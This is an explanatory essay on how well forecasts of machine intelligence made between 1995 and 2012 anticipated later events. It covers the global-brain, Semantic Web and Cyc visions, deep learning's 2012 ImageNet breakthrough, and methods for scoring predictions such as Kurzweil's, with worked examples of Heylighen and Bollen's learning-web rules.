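# How well forecasts of machine intelligence from 1995 to 2012 anticipated what happened

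## What people expected of machine intelligence from 1995 to 2012, and what came

Artificial intelligence (AI), or machine intelligence, is the ability of computers to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, answering a question or proving a theorem. Research on it dates back to the 1950s, as do forecasts of when it would arrive and what would bring it about. Forecasts from 1995 to 2012 are distinctive because the World Wide Web was spreading at the time. Kelly (2005), in *We Are the Web*, an essay for the technology magazine Wired, wrote that the Web had more than 600 billion pages, about 100 for every person alive.

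Many people thought the web was so large that it would play some part in making machines intelligent. Some expected the web itself to become an intelligent system as people used it. Others expected publishers to add data to their pages that software could process. Another school, which had started before the web existed, wanted to type human knowledge into a computer fact by fact.

The leading AI systems of December 2026 are instead neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes mostly from examples and only to a small extent from written rules. Some forecasters from 1995 to 2012 argued from the growth of computing power and from learning on data, which makes them a natural comparison. How well did both groups anticipate what happened, and does their record help anyone judging an AI forecast today?

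### Three families of forecast

The web of the mid-1990s was hard to search. Site owners added links by hand, each using their own judgement, and Heylighen and Bollen (1996) called the result "mostly labyrinthine" in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*. They proposed a remedy modelled on the brain, where connections between cells grow stronger with use. Software would strengthen the links that many readers followed and weaken the rest. It would also propose new links. If readers often went from page A to page B and then to page C, a direct link from A to C would probably be useful. They argued that the web could then begin to learn and later to think. This is emergent web intelligence, the idea that the web and its users would together become an intelligent system.

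The idea had a small literature. Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, credits the physicist Peter Russell with the phrase "global brain". He also discusses the computer scientist Valentin Turchin, the futurologist Joël de Rosnay, the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress and the mathematician Ben Goertzel. Heylighen's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* describes Goertzel's 1996 proposal for a "WorldWideBrain", whose intelligence would arise from a community of programs on computers around the world. Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of Wired, wrote for more general readers. Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet includes his 1994 statement that "a global mind also emerges in a network culture". By 2005 he was describing the whole web as one "Machine" that people teach whenever they click a link or tag a photograph.

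The Semantic Web was meant to solve a different problem, that only people could understand web pages. A person who opens a clinic's page sees that Dr Hartman works there on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. A program in 2001 could process the page's layout and keywords but could not reliably extract its meaning. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) proposed that publishers add a layer of data for software, with every term defined on the web. The proposal carried weight because Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web in 1989 and directed the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets its technical standards. Its expectations of machine intelligence were modest. The three expected machines to comprehend documents and data with this kind of markup, "not human speech and writings", and they thought that useful automation did not require anything like the talking computers of science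 fiction.

Their scheme relied on ontologies, which are formal lists of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. In the article's example, an ontology might define an address as a type of location and add the rule that if an address uses a city code, and that city code goes with a state code, then the address has that state code too. A program can then work out that a Cornell University address in Ithaca is in New York State, even if nobody entered that fact.

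Programs called agents would use all this to carry out multi-step tasks for users. The article opens with an example in which Lucy's mother needs physical therapy. Lucy's agent retrieves the prescription, looks for well-rated clinics within 20 miles that the insurance covers, and tries to match their open appointments with Lucy's and her brother's schedules.

Knowledge engineering, which means building an intelligent system by writing its facts and rules by hand, is older than the web. Its best-known products were expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's rules, such as which drug suits which infection. They could perform impressively within their specialities but were "brittle", a word that *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) takes from John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. He meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually fail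 to recognise their own limits. For example, a program with hundreds of rules about infections might prescribe an antibiotic for a patient whose record gives a date of death.

Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense that people rarely state, such as the fact that you have to be awake to eat. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had taken a person-century of work and produced about a million hand-made assertions. He thought that both language understanding and machine learning required such knowledge. A reader must already know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and people learn at the edge of what they already know. He had concluded that language understanding and machine learning "would probably never scale up" unless somebody first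 supplied a critical mass of common sense by hand. With Cyc nearing that point, his hopes for both over the following ten years were "very high".

The three families overlapped. Lenat offered Cyc as a possible standard ontology for the web, while Heylighen and Bollen thought their learning web would answer questions better if its links also carried fixed meanings such as "is a" or "has part". The families differed most over who would do the work: ordinary users in passing, the publishers of web pages, or a paid staff of knowledge enterers.

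### Networks that learn from examples

A neural network, for all its biological name, is a long piece of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the working of a single unit, or neuron, in one line:

x = w₁f(z₁) + w₂f(z₂) + w₃f(z₃)

Here the f(z) terms are the outputs of three earlier neurons, and the w terms are weights, the adjustable numbers. The neuron passes on x if x is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the incoming values are 2, 1 and 4 and the weights are 0.5, −3 and 0.25. The total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the neuron passes on 0. If the middle weight were −1 instead, the total would be 1, and the neuron would pass on 1 to the next neurons. A large enough network can name the animal in a photograph if its weights are suitable, but its answers are worthless if the weights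 are random.

Training data are the examples that software uses to set the weights, such as a photograph of a leopard labelled "leopard". Training starts from random weights. The software runs the photograph through the network, compares the answer with the label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many times with other photographs. Nobody writes a rule about spots or whiskers, which is the main difference from knowledge engineering.

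Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its input. In a network for photographs, the first layer typically comes to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as an eye or a wheel. Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto, who wrote "More data = good" in their slides, built a network with seven layers of weights and 60 million weights in all. Training it took about a week on two graphics chips.

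A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the words "You have to be awake to", it computes a probability for every possible next word, and a good model gives "eat" or "drive" a much higher probability than "snore". Nobody has to label the text for this training, because the next word is already there. Ordinary web pages can therefore serve as training data, even though they were written for people and have no markup to indicate their meaning.

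### From the image contest of 2012 to December 2026

The 2012 ImageNet challenge makes that year a sensible cut-off. From 2010, the contest invited research groups to write software that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected photographs from Flickr and search engines, took the categories from WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings, and had people label the pictures through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 2012 edition had about 1.4 million labelled images, compared with fewer than 22,000 in that year's edition of the older PASCAL contest. Programs are usually scored by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matches the label.

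The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that no group entered a deep learning model in either year. The Toronto network was the only such entry in 2012, and it won with an error of 16.4%, 9.4 points lower than the 2011 winner's. The next team had 26.2%.

Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks of the same type. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, puts the error of a trained person on this task at about 5%. The winning program in 2015 had a lower error, 3.57%, and the organisers retired the classification contest after the winning error reached 2.25% in 2017. Forecasting the rise of deep learning was much riskier before 2012, when forecasters did not yet have that year's result to go on.

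The next advances were in language. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that handles long texts well and runs efficiently on many chips at once. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could write fluent prose and answer questions without special training in the subject. OpenAI brought such a model to the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022.

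Agents followed, but they worked differently from Lucy's. Developers connected language models to search engines, code editors and other tools. The model produces the next step as text, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Such an agent can use a clinic's web page that has no ontology behind it.

By late 2026 these methods were being used on the most famous open problems in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on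 how the prime numbers are distributed. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step of the proof.

Mathematics is a convenient yardstick because a computer can check the result, which leaves little room for the old argument about whether a machine has "really" done it. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which people write mathematics precisely enough for software to verify. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Formal logic did arrive on a vast scale, but the knowledge engineers of the 1990s had expected people to write it.

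### Why these forecasts are worth scoring

Most of the dates given in AI forecasts from 1995 to 2012 have passed, and forecasts without dates can be compared with at least fourteen years of events. Most disputes about current forecasts cannot be settled yet, because their dates are still ahead. The earlier forecasters were also well placed to know their subject. Berners-Lee had invented the web, and Lenat had run one of the largest projects in AI for a decade, so ignorance of the field is unlikely to explain such forecasters' mistakes.

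Forecasters could not see which method would win, although neural networks were already known. Heylighen and Bollen borrowed a learning rule from that field, and Lenat mentioned neural nets among the sources that future applications might combine with Cyc. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" the relevant type of network until the 2012 contest (quoted in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*). Before that autumn, a forecaster could know of the method and still have good reason to expect another to succeed. Today's forecasters may be in the same position with some method that most researchers now neglect.

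Hindsight is the main hazard in judging these forecasts. Kelly wrote in 2005 that the links between captions and pictures on Flickr "form a neural net that can learn". He meant that the web itself would learn as people used it, but today the sentence reads like a description of how companies train image models on captioned photographs from the web. A reader who judges the sentence as a whole could therefore call it either right or wrong. A fair assessment separates what Kelly expected to exist from how he thought it would come about, by when, and through whose work.

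## How to turn a vision into claims and score them

A vision describes a future that its author wants or expects, often without dates or tests. A forecast is a statement about the future that events can show to be right or wrong. Much of what people wrote about machine intelligence from 1995 to 2012 is vision, so anyone who wants to score it has to extract the forecasts first. That requires choices, most of which a reasonable person could make differently.

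Ray Kurzweil's forecasts show how much the choices matter. Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text scanning and speech recognition, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. The book makes many predictions about life in 2009 and more about 2019, 2029 and 2099, most of them based on his belief that computing power would keep growing exponentially. Several people, including Kurzweil, have scored his forecasts, and the share they judged correct ranges from 7% to 94%.

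### Collecting forecasts and finding the original words

The forecasts people still quote are the easiest to collect, but they are a poor guide to the rest, because people tend to remember a forecast that turned out strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong. A scorer can instead use a list drawn up for another purpose. Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of futurists, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, which kept him from picking people whose results he already knew. But people still get onto such a list by being famous. A wide search avoids that problem but takes much longer, and people search the places they already know.

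Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found this in a collection of 65 published forecasts of roughly human-level AI. Five were made before 1971 by the field's earliest scientists. Another 18 came from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups made up about 70% of the collection. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had assembled the original version. One of the 1990s futurists had co-founded the institute, which had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. People who moved in machine-learning circles might have collected a quite different set of forecasts.

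Missing forecasts also distort the sample. Most early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would advance, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason than optimists to write their views down. A percentage calculated from the surviving forecasts therefore describes a few vocal groups and may be far from the true figure for experts in general. Researchers can also disagree about a fixed collection of forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala saw no visible difference between experts and non-experts in theirs, while AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* found that the groups looked fairly different in an edited version of the same data.

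The next step is to read the original. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, as Muehlhauser points out, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and in services that need face-to-face contact. He was forecasting what machines could do, not that they would take over all work. A 1970 article in Life magazine is the source of another much-quoted forecast, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. It attributed the line to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, who denied having said it. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes feats that its robot could not perform. A scorer who relied on later books might well count the line as a failed forecast by Minsky, despite his denial.

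A forecaster's later restatements can't replace the original forecast. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) judged Kurzweil on his 1999 book alone, because a correct statement about 2009 is far more impressive if made in 1999 than in 2008.

### Splitting a text into claims

A claim is one statement that a scorer can judge separately, and the number of claims in a text depends on who counts them. The science journalist John Rennie reports in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that in January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in his 1999 book. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 for 2009. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, found 172 statements in the same material.

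Splitting a forecast into small claims shows which part failed, but it can also inflate the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. An assessor who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* had marked the first claim false and the second true, so the passage would score 50% even though its only bold claim was wrong. Splitting can also lower a score unfairly, because four claims that depend on one failed assumption count as four misses.

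A forecast is also worth scoring as a whole, because getting every part right is harder than getting any one part right. Suppose a forecast has six independent parts, each with an 80% chance of coming true. The chance that all six come true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Readers rarely notice this, because each added detail makes the forecast more vivid and therefore easier to believe.

Kurzweil's forecast about wireless components is a good test. It begins "Cables are disappearing" and continues that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard" use short-distance wireless technology to communicate. Kurzweil marked it correct. He argued that he had not claimed the cables would be gone already, and that Bluetooth and Wi-Fi were spreading. Other readings are possible:

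| How the scorer reads it | Verdict for 2009 |
|---|---|
| As a whole, by its first sentence | Hit |
| As a whole, where every listed component must usually be wireless | Miss, because desktop displays nearly always had a cable |
| As six claims, one for the trend and one for each component | One hit (the trend), one miss (displays), four undecidable without sales figures |

Kurzweil offers no sales figures for mice, microphones, printers or keyboards. Wireless headphones and mice are ordinary in December 2026, but most desktop screens still have a cable. On the strictest reading, the prediction is therefore still wrong after 17 years, even though the world looks much as Kurzweil described it.

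### Destination, mechanism, timing and labour

Dividing a forecast by content makes different authors easier to compare than dividing it by sentence, because sentence breaks depend on an author's style. The content can be divided into four parts: the destination is what will exist, the mechanism is what will bring it about, the timing is the date by which it will happen, and the labour is who will do the work that the forecast needs. Authors often leave the labour unstated.

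In Kurzweil's forecast about cables, the destination is a desk without wires, the mechanism is short-range radio, and the timing is 2009. He does not mention labour, but people had to agree on a common radio standard and manufacturers had to build it into cheap devices, and this work went well. In other forecasts the labour is the weakest part, because the forecaster assumes that millions of people will take on a tedious job for no obvious reward.

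A single overall score hides whether a forecast was right about the outcome, the mechanism, or both. Luu gave futurists credit when what they predicted happened in a way they had not foreseen. He notes that a strict reading would have lowered their scores, since many had said it would happen because of their mechanism. Both policies are defensible, but separate verdicts on outcome and mechanism serve readers with different needs. Someone judging whether a technology will exist cares mostly about the outcome, while someone deciding which research to fund needs the mechanism to be right.

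Each claim gets one of four verdicts. A hit means what the author described happened. A partial hit means a substantial part of it happened, or it happened only for some of the people or uses the author had in mind. A miss means it did not happen. A claim is undecidable if its wording is too loose to test or the evidence is missing.

### Criteria, baselines and dates

A resolution criterion is the observation, fixed beforehand, that settles whether a claim came true. Forecasters can supply it themselves. Two years before grading his forecasts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) had attached dates to them: "by" a certain year, "no earlier than" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. Almost no forecasters supplied criteria in the 1990s, so anyone scoring an old forecast has to write the criterion already knowing what happened.

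Hindsight bias tends to make people who know an outcome think it was easier to foresee than it was. They also read vague statements as if the author had meant that outcome. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, gave his assessors the example "Two mighty towers will fall". After September 2001 it sounds like a prophecy, but beforehand it could have meant the decline of two institutions or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. He therefore told them to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it, and to give no benefit of the doubt for ambiguity. Hindsight bias also works against forecasters, because a correct forecast looks obvious once the result is familiar.

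The vagueness in a forecast is usually in its words of quantity. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". In 2010 he counted music players clipped to sleeves as examples, and he cited a jacket with hidden pockets for gadgets. He had also expected three-dimensional chips to be in common use by 2009, and insisted that they were. IEEE Spectrum cited in response a market survey projecting that such chips would have about 6% of the market outside memory by 2015. If "common" can cover a 6% share, it is too vague to score. A scorer can avoid the argument by choosing a threshold, say half of new devices, before looking for the figures. The threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

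A claim can pass its criterion and still be worth little if it doesn't beat a baseline, which is a simple rival forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues". In February 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, in the sense that they would shrink into clothing and surroundings. Rennie objects that if phones and tablets satisfy this, it had already happened, since the BlackBerry phone and the Treo had been on sale since 2002. On that reading, a forecast of "no change" would have done as well. It would also have done as well as Kurzweil's prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue, which assessors judged the most accurate of his forecasts for 2019.

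Numerical forecasts are easy to compare with simple baselines. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest was 25.8% in 2011. For 2012, assuming no change would have given 25.8% again, and assuming the trend continued, with another drop of 2.4 points, would have given 23.4%. The actual figure was 16.4%. Someone who had forecast 20% would have been wrong by 3.6 points, but would deserve credit for coming closer than the trend, which was off by 7 points, and no change, which was off by 9.4.

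Armstrong told his assessors not to penalise trivial predictions, so "Computers will get faster" counted as true. This protects forecasters from hindsight, but it means his percentages measure accuracy without showing how much skill was involved. Armstrong and colleagues thought Kurzweil's result was impressive because many of his statements were specific, but they call this a subjective impression and had no other forecaster's score to compare it with.

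The last choice is the date on which to judge a claim. In the 1999 book Kurzweil expected the best supercomputers to reach 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations a second, by 2009. In 2010 he pointed out that IBM was building such a machine for 2012. The claim is a miss if judged on its stated date but clearly a hit if judged in December 2026, since the fastest machines passed 1,000 petaflops in 2022. The first verdict matters to anyone who has to plan, and Kurzweil thinks that most inventions fail because of their timing. The second separates forecasters who were too early from those who were wrong. It is also more generous, because most technological claims stay true once they become true, so waiting turns misses into hits and seldom the reverse. Each claim therefore gets both verdicts, though the first is undecidable if the author gave no date.

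### What happens when the scorer changes

Kurzweil rated 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a year or two. Together these make up 86% of the total. He rated 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He had been even more generous in January, when he counted 102 out of 108 as correct.

For his own assessment, Armstrong recruited volunteers through two internet forums. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the 172 statements in a different random order and marked as many as they could on a five-point scale (true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false). Of their 531 judgments, 42% were on the true side (27% "true" and 15% "weakly true") and 46% were on the false side. One volunteer marked all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the judgments, but averaging by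 volunteer changed the results by only about one percentage point. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, could choose which statements to judge. According to Armstrong's summary, they put only 30% on the true side, and he concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts. His call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, offered 105 statements in random order, to be rated on the same scale. Thirty-four people returned answers. More than half of their judgments were "false", the strongest negative option, and only about a quarter were on the true side of the scale.

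| Scorer | What they scored | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same statements, less one | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | about 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions | 7% |

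Luu's figure comes from a different list, so it does not directly contradict the others. He also objects to counting "weakly true" as true because, he argues, a statement that is only weakly true is false as written. Under his rule, the nine volunteers' 42% becomes 27%.

The gap between 86% and 42% is harder to explain. Lateness cannot account for much of it, because Armstrong counted everything that had come true by the end of 2011, which is roughly the margin Kurzweil allowed himself. Splitting may account for some, but most of it probably comes from how the scorers interpreted the wording. Kurzweil read "personal computers" broadly enough to include music players, but he defended "cables are disappearing" by its exact wording. Both readings are defensible, and both favour him. Bias in self-scoring usually takes this form, with few outright falsehoods and many close calls decided in the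 forecaster's favour. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model of exponential trends deserves more attention than his own judgment, since someone who grades himself so generously is probably learning little from his mistakes.

Kurzweil complains, fairly, that critics pick a handful of failures and ignore the rest. One critic listed five false predictions and three accurate ones out of 147. The random order in Armstrong's method prevents this kind of selection, but the volunteers may not have heard of some products that existed. A reader of the results suggested showing them Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many changed their minds, which would be a good test.

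Having more scorers shows how much of a result is one person's taste. Among the 34 who judged the 2019 statements, the standard deviation of the marks for a statement averaged 0.97, where 0 would mean perfect agreement and 2 the greatest possible disagreement. They agreed completely on only five statements, all marked false. But extra scorers cannot remove a bias they all share, and people who volunteer to grade a futurist may have more in common than most people do. One check is to give half of them the opposite of each statement. If most scorers in one half mark "cables are disappearing" true and most in the other mark "cables are not disappearing" true, the wording is too loose for either verdict to mean much.

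### Probabilities and the Brier score

Hits and misses treat a confident forecaster and a hesitant one alike. If both say that something will happen and it does not, both get a miss, even if one was certain and the other thought it slightly better than even. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes the difference into account. For N forecasts it is

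B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

Anna and Ben forecast three events, of which the first two happen and the third does not. Anna gives each event 90%, so her score is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81)/3, or about 0.28. Ben gives each 70% and scores (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.49)/3, or about 0.22. Somebody who knows nothing and gives 50% every time scores 0.25. Anna was right two times out of three and still did worse than the person who knew nothing, because she was so sure about the third.

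Most old visions cannot be given a Brier score, because their authors stated no probabilities. A scorer could assume that Kurzweil meant 100% every time, but then each hit would score 0 and each miss 1, so the average would just be the share of misses. The assumption may also overstate how certain he was. Words such as Lenat's "probably" are too vague to score, since a failed claim gets 0.36 if the word means 60% and 0.81 if it means 90%. Early surveys also lack probabilities. Muehlhauser describes one from 1972 in which 67 computer scientists chose a period for the arrival of human-level machines, apparently without being asked how sure they were. Verdicts in words are less precise than a Brier score, but they don't require a scorer to invent probabilities.

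### Scoring a call to action

Some of the best-known texts of the period are appeals, such as the call by Berners-Lee and his co-authors for a Semantic Web. One could object that an appeal cannot be marked right or wrong. An appeal that people ignore has failed to persuade them, but it is not a false statement about the future.

The objection is partly right, and the four-part division can accommodate it. Armstrong and colleagues treat a plan as a conditional forecast that anyone who carries it out will reach the goal, which is a claim about mechanism. If people did the work and the result did not follow, the forecast is a miss; if nobody did the work, it is undecidable and the plan's author keeps the benefit of the doubt. Whether people would do the work is a separate claim, about labour. An author who only urges people to act has not made that claim, but one who describes the finished system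 in daily use, as in the story of Lucy's agent, has at least suggested it. Readers commit money and years of their lives on the strength of such suggestions.

Appeals need careful scoring because a successful one helps bring about what it describes, so a hit may reflect the author's influence more than their foresight. A warning can look like a miss if people heeded it and prevented the outcome it described.

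A scorer can also extract a claim that the author never made. Armstrong and colleagues derived forecasts even from the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980, which holds that a man who follows written rules for answering in Chinese need not understand any Chinese. Searle set no limit on what machines might do, but they took the intuitions behind his argument to imply that researchers would not succeed in building AI out of hand-written symbols, and they scored that claim as correct. Their reading is reasonable, but they made it in 2014, when that approach had been in decline for decades. They advise scorers to look for the most reasonable testable version of an argument, without strengthening arguments they like or weakening those they dislike. If a scorer prints the author's own words beside the extracted claim, readers can check whether the scorer strengthened or weakened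 the argument.

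## Forecasts that the web would learn from its own links

Two supporters of emergent web intelligence set out in detail how it would work, although it sounds like the vaguest of the three families. Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen, researchers at the Free University of Brussels, wrote rules by which a web could learn, chose numbers for them and let the public try them out. Heylighen wrote that none of the other proposals he had read was very clear about how an intelligent network would learn, think or solve problems. Their version is the best one to score because a scorer can check its mechanism as well as the outcome it predicted.

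### How the learning web would work

The rules follow a 1949 proposal by the psychologist Donald Hebb about learning in the brain, with a reader who opens one page after another playing the part of two cells that fire in succession. Every possible link from a page X to a page Y has a strength S(X, Y), and each page lists its strongest links first. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, used three rules:

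| Rule | What a reader does | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Goes from A to B | S(A, B) rises by 1 |
| Transitivity | Goes from A to B and then to C | S(A, C) rises by 0.5 |
| Symmetry | Goes from A to B | S(B, A) rises by 0.3 |

The frequency rule strengthens links that people use, while the transitivity and symmetry rules propose new ones. The proposed links gain less strength because no reader has chosen them yet. Bollen and Heylighen called the exact amounts "largely arbitrary".

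Suppose a website has a page about dogs (A), a page about vets (B) and a page about pet insurance (C). All link strengths start at 0, and a page displays a new link once its strength reaches 2. The site's owner has linked dogs to vets and vets to insurance. Four readers go from dogs through vets to insurance. Each trip adds 0.5 to the strength of the shortcut from dogs to insurance, so it reaches 2 and appears on the dog page. The next six readers click on it.

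| Link | After four trips from A through B to C | After six more trips straight from A to C |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | 4 |
| B to C | 4 | 4 |
| A to C | 2 | 8 |
| B to A | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C to B | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C to A | 0 | 1.8 |

The shortcut now ranks above the link to the vets, even though the vet link has lost no strength. Heylighen and Bollen wrote that rarely used links would become "weaker", but these rules never subtract strength, so a link weakens only relative to other links. *Learning Webs*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, describes a later version that gives a pair of pages a smaller reward the more time or steps a reader takes between them. This version doesn't remove earlier rewards either.

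In the example, the shortcut would still have gained 3 points if the six readers had ignored it and gone through the vet page again. This is a small flaw, because Bollen and Heylighen expected direct clicks to separate good suggestions from bad ones. A bad suggestion might be a link from "cat" to "cheese", created because people had gone from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese".

Software agents would search this network by spreading activation. An agent gives its starting pages some activation, a number for how relevant they seem, and passes it along their links. A page that several routes reach adds up what arrives:

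a(j) = Σ a(i) × w(i, j)

where a(i) is the activation of page i and w(i, j) is the strength of its link to page j, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Heylighen and Bollen imagined an owner whose dog keeps licking a mirror. A keyword search would miss an article about animals that touch glass, but activation could pass from "dog" to "animal" and from "mirror" to "glass". If "dog" and "mirror" start at 1, their links to "animal" and "glass" have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and both of those pages link to the article with a strength of 0.5, the article receives 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. The agent would send copies of itself down several links at once, and stop copying when the activation fell below a threshold, so that agents did not swamp the network.

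### What the experiments found

Bollen and Heylighen ran two experiments in 1995, three months apart. Each began with the 150 most frequent English nouns, joined by random links. Each page showed one noun and the ten nouns most strongly linked from it, and visitors from newsgroups and mailing lists clicked from one noun to another. Over 600 people took part in each experiment, making about ten clicks each.

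The lists soon made sense. The one for "mind" began with "table", "order" and "figure", but after 600 clicks across the network it began with "thought", "idea" and "research". The second network formed nine groups of related words, including one with "age", "century", "evening" and "week". At least six of its 20 strongest links had first gained strength from transitivity or symmetry, so the suggestions had some influence on the result. In *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, Bollen and Heylighen report a correlation of 0.58 between the two final networks, where 1 would mean a perfect match. That is respectable, since different people had trained them from different random starts and only the second used symmetry.

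But the learning was uneven because readers drifted towards a cluster of words about thinking, and words outside it got too little traffic to develop good links. Symmetry reduced this problem in the second experiment by creating ways out of the cluster.

The pair also asked whether a network would match the associations in its readers' heads. They could not measure those, so they wrote a program with known associations and had it train 20 new networks. The networks correlated 0.79 with one another and 0.82 with the program's associations. But those associations came from the networks that people had trained earlier, which the pair admitted looked circular. The simulation shows that the rules can copy a set of associations fairly well, but not that people would find things faster on the resulting web, which was the practical reason for building it.

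Heylighen tested spreading activation less thoroughly, by having the network play a word-guessing game from French television. Given the clues "control" and "society", it returned "government". He thought it played about as well as a person within its 150-word vocabulary, but gave no scores.

### The forecast for 2005

A forecast in June 2000 first gave the learning web a date, saying that it could be working "within just five years". "Could" might mean only that the technology would permit it, but the ordinary reading is that people would be using such a web by June 2005. A fair test is whether links between pages on independent sites rearranged themselves as people used them.

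| Part | Claim | June 2005 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | The web reorganises itself according to use | Miss | Partial hit |
| Mechanism | Servers apply the rules to their own pages and exchange the results | Miss | Miss |
| Timing | Within five years | Miss | Miss |
| Labour | Readers teach the web by browsing, and server operators install the system | Partial hit | Partial hit |

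The web had not become an intelligent network by December 2005, when Principia Cybernetica Web still said only that extending the rules to the whole web "might produce" one. As of December 2026, search engines and recommendation services rearrange what people see according to what others chose, but the links on an ordinary page stay as its author wrote them. Readers did their share of the work, mostly without noticing, but server operators did not. Even the partly correct forecasts deserve limited credit, because Amazon was already recommending products based on other customers' purchases in 2000, so a forecast of "no change" would have been just as accurate on this point.

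### Claims in the Global Brain FAQ

Heylighen set out the wider vision later in 2000, in *The Global Brain FAQ* on the Principia Cybernetica Web. The four statements scored below have no dates attached, so the verdicts are as of December 2026.

One obstacle was that servers would have to cooperate. When a reader arrives at page C, the web's standard protocol can tell C's server that the reader came from B. Transitivity also requires the page before that, A, and C's server would then have to ask A's server to strengthen A's link to C. Bollen and Heylighen point out in *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web* that the web has no level of control above the individual server, so the operators would have to agree on a new standard, which they never did. Browsers have instead come to share less information. Since 2020, Chrome by default has told a new site which site a visitor came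 from, but not which page.

A forecast that servers would agree would therefore have been wrong, but Heylighen didn't quite make one. He presented agreement as a condition, and he correctly expected the process to be "fraught with technical, economical and political problems".

Heylighen also considered an alternative in which a company would keep "a huge centralized database" of links and their changing weights and feed it with the browsing behaviour of millions of people, much as Google and Alexa already did. He thought this would probably be only a short-term solution, because it fitted poorly with the distributed nature of a global brain. That forecast was wrong, as companies such as Google and Amazon still run search and recommendation centrally more than 26 years later. He had discounted the centralized design because it did not suit his idea, which is a poor guide to what companies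 will pay for. In a 2011 interview with Ben Goertzel, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called commercial secrecy "a major obstacle" to a true global brain. He strongly suspected that YouTube's recommendations could be much more efficient, but could not show it without seeing the algorithm.

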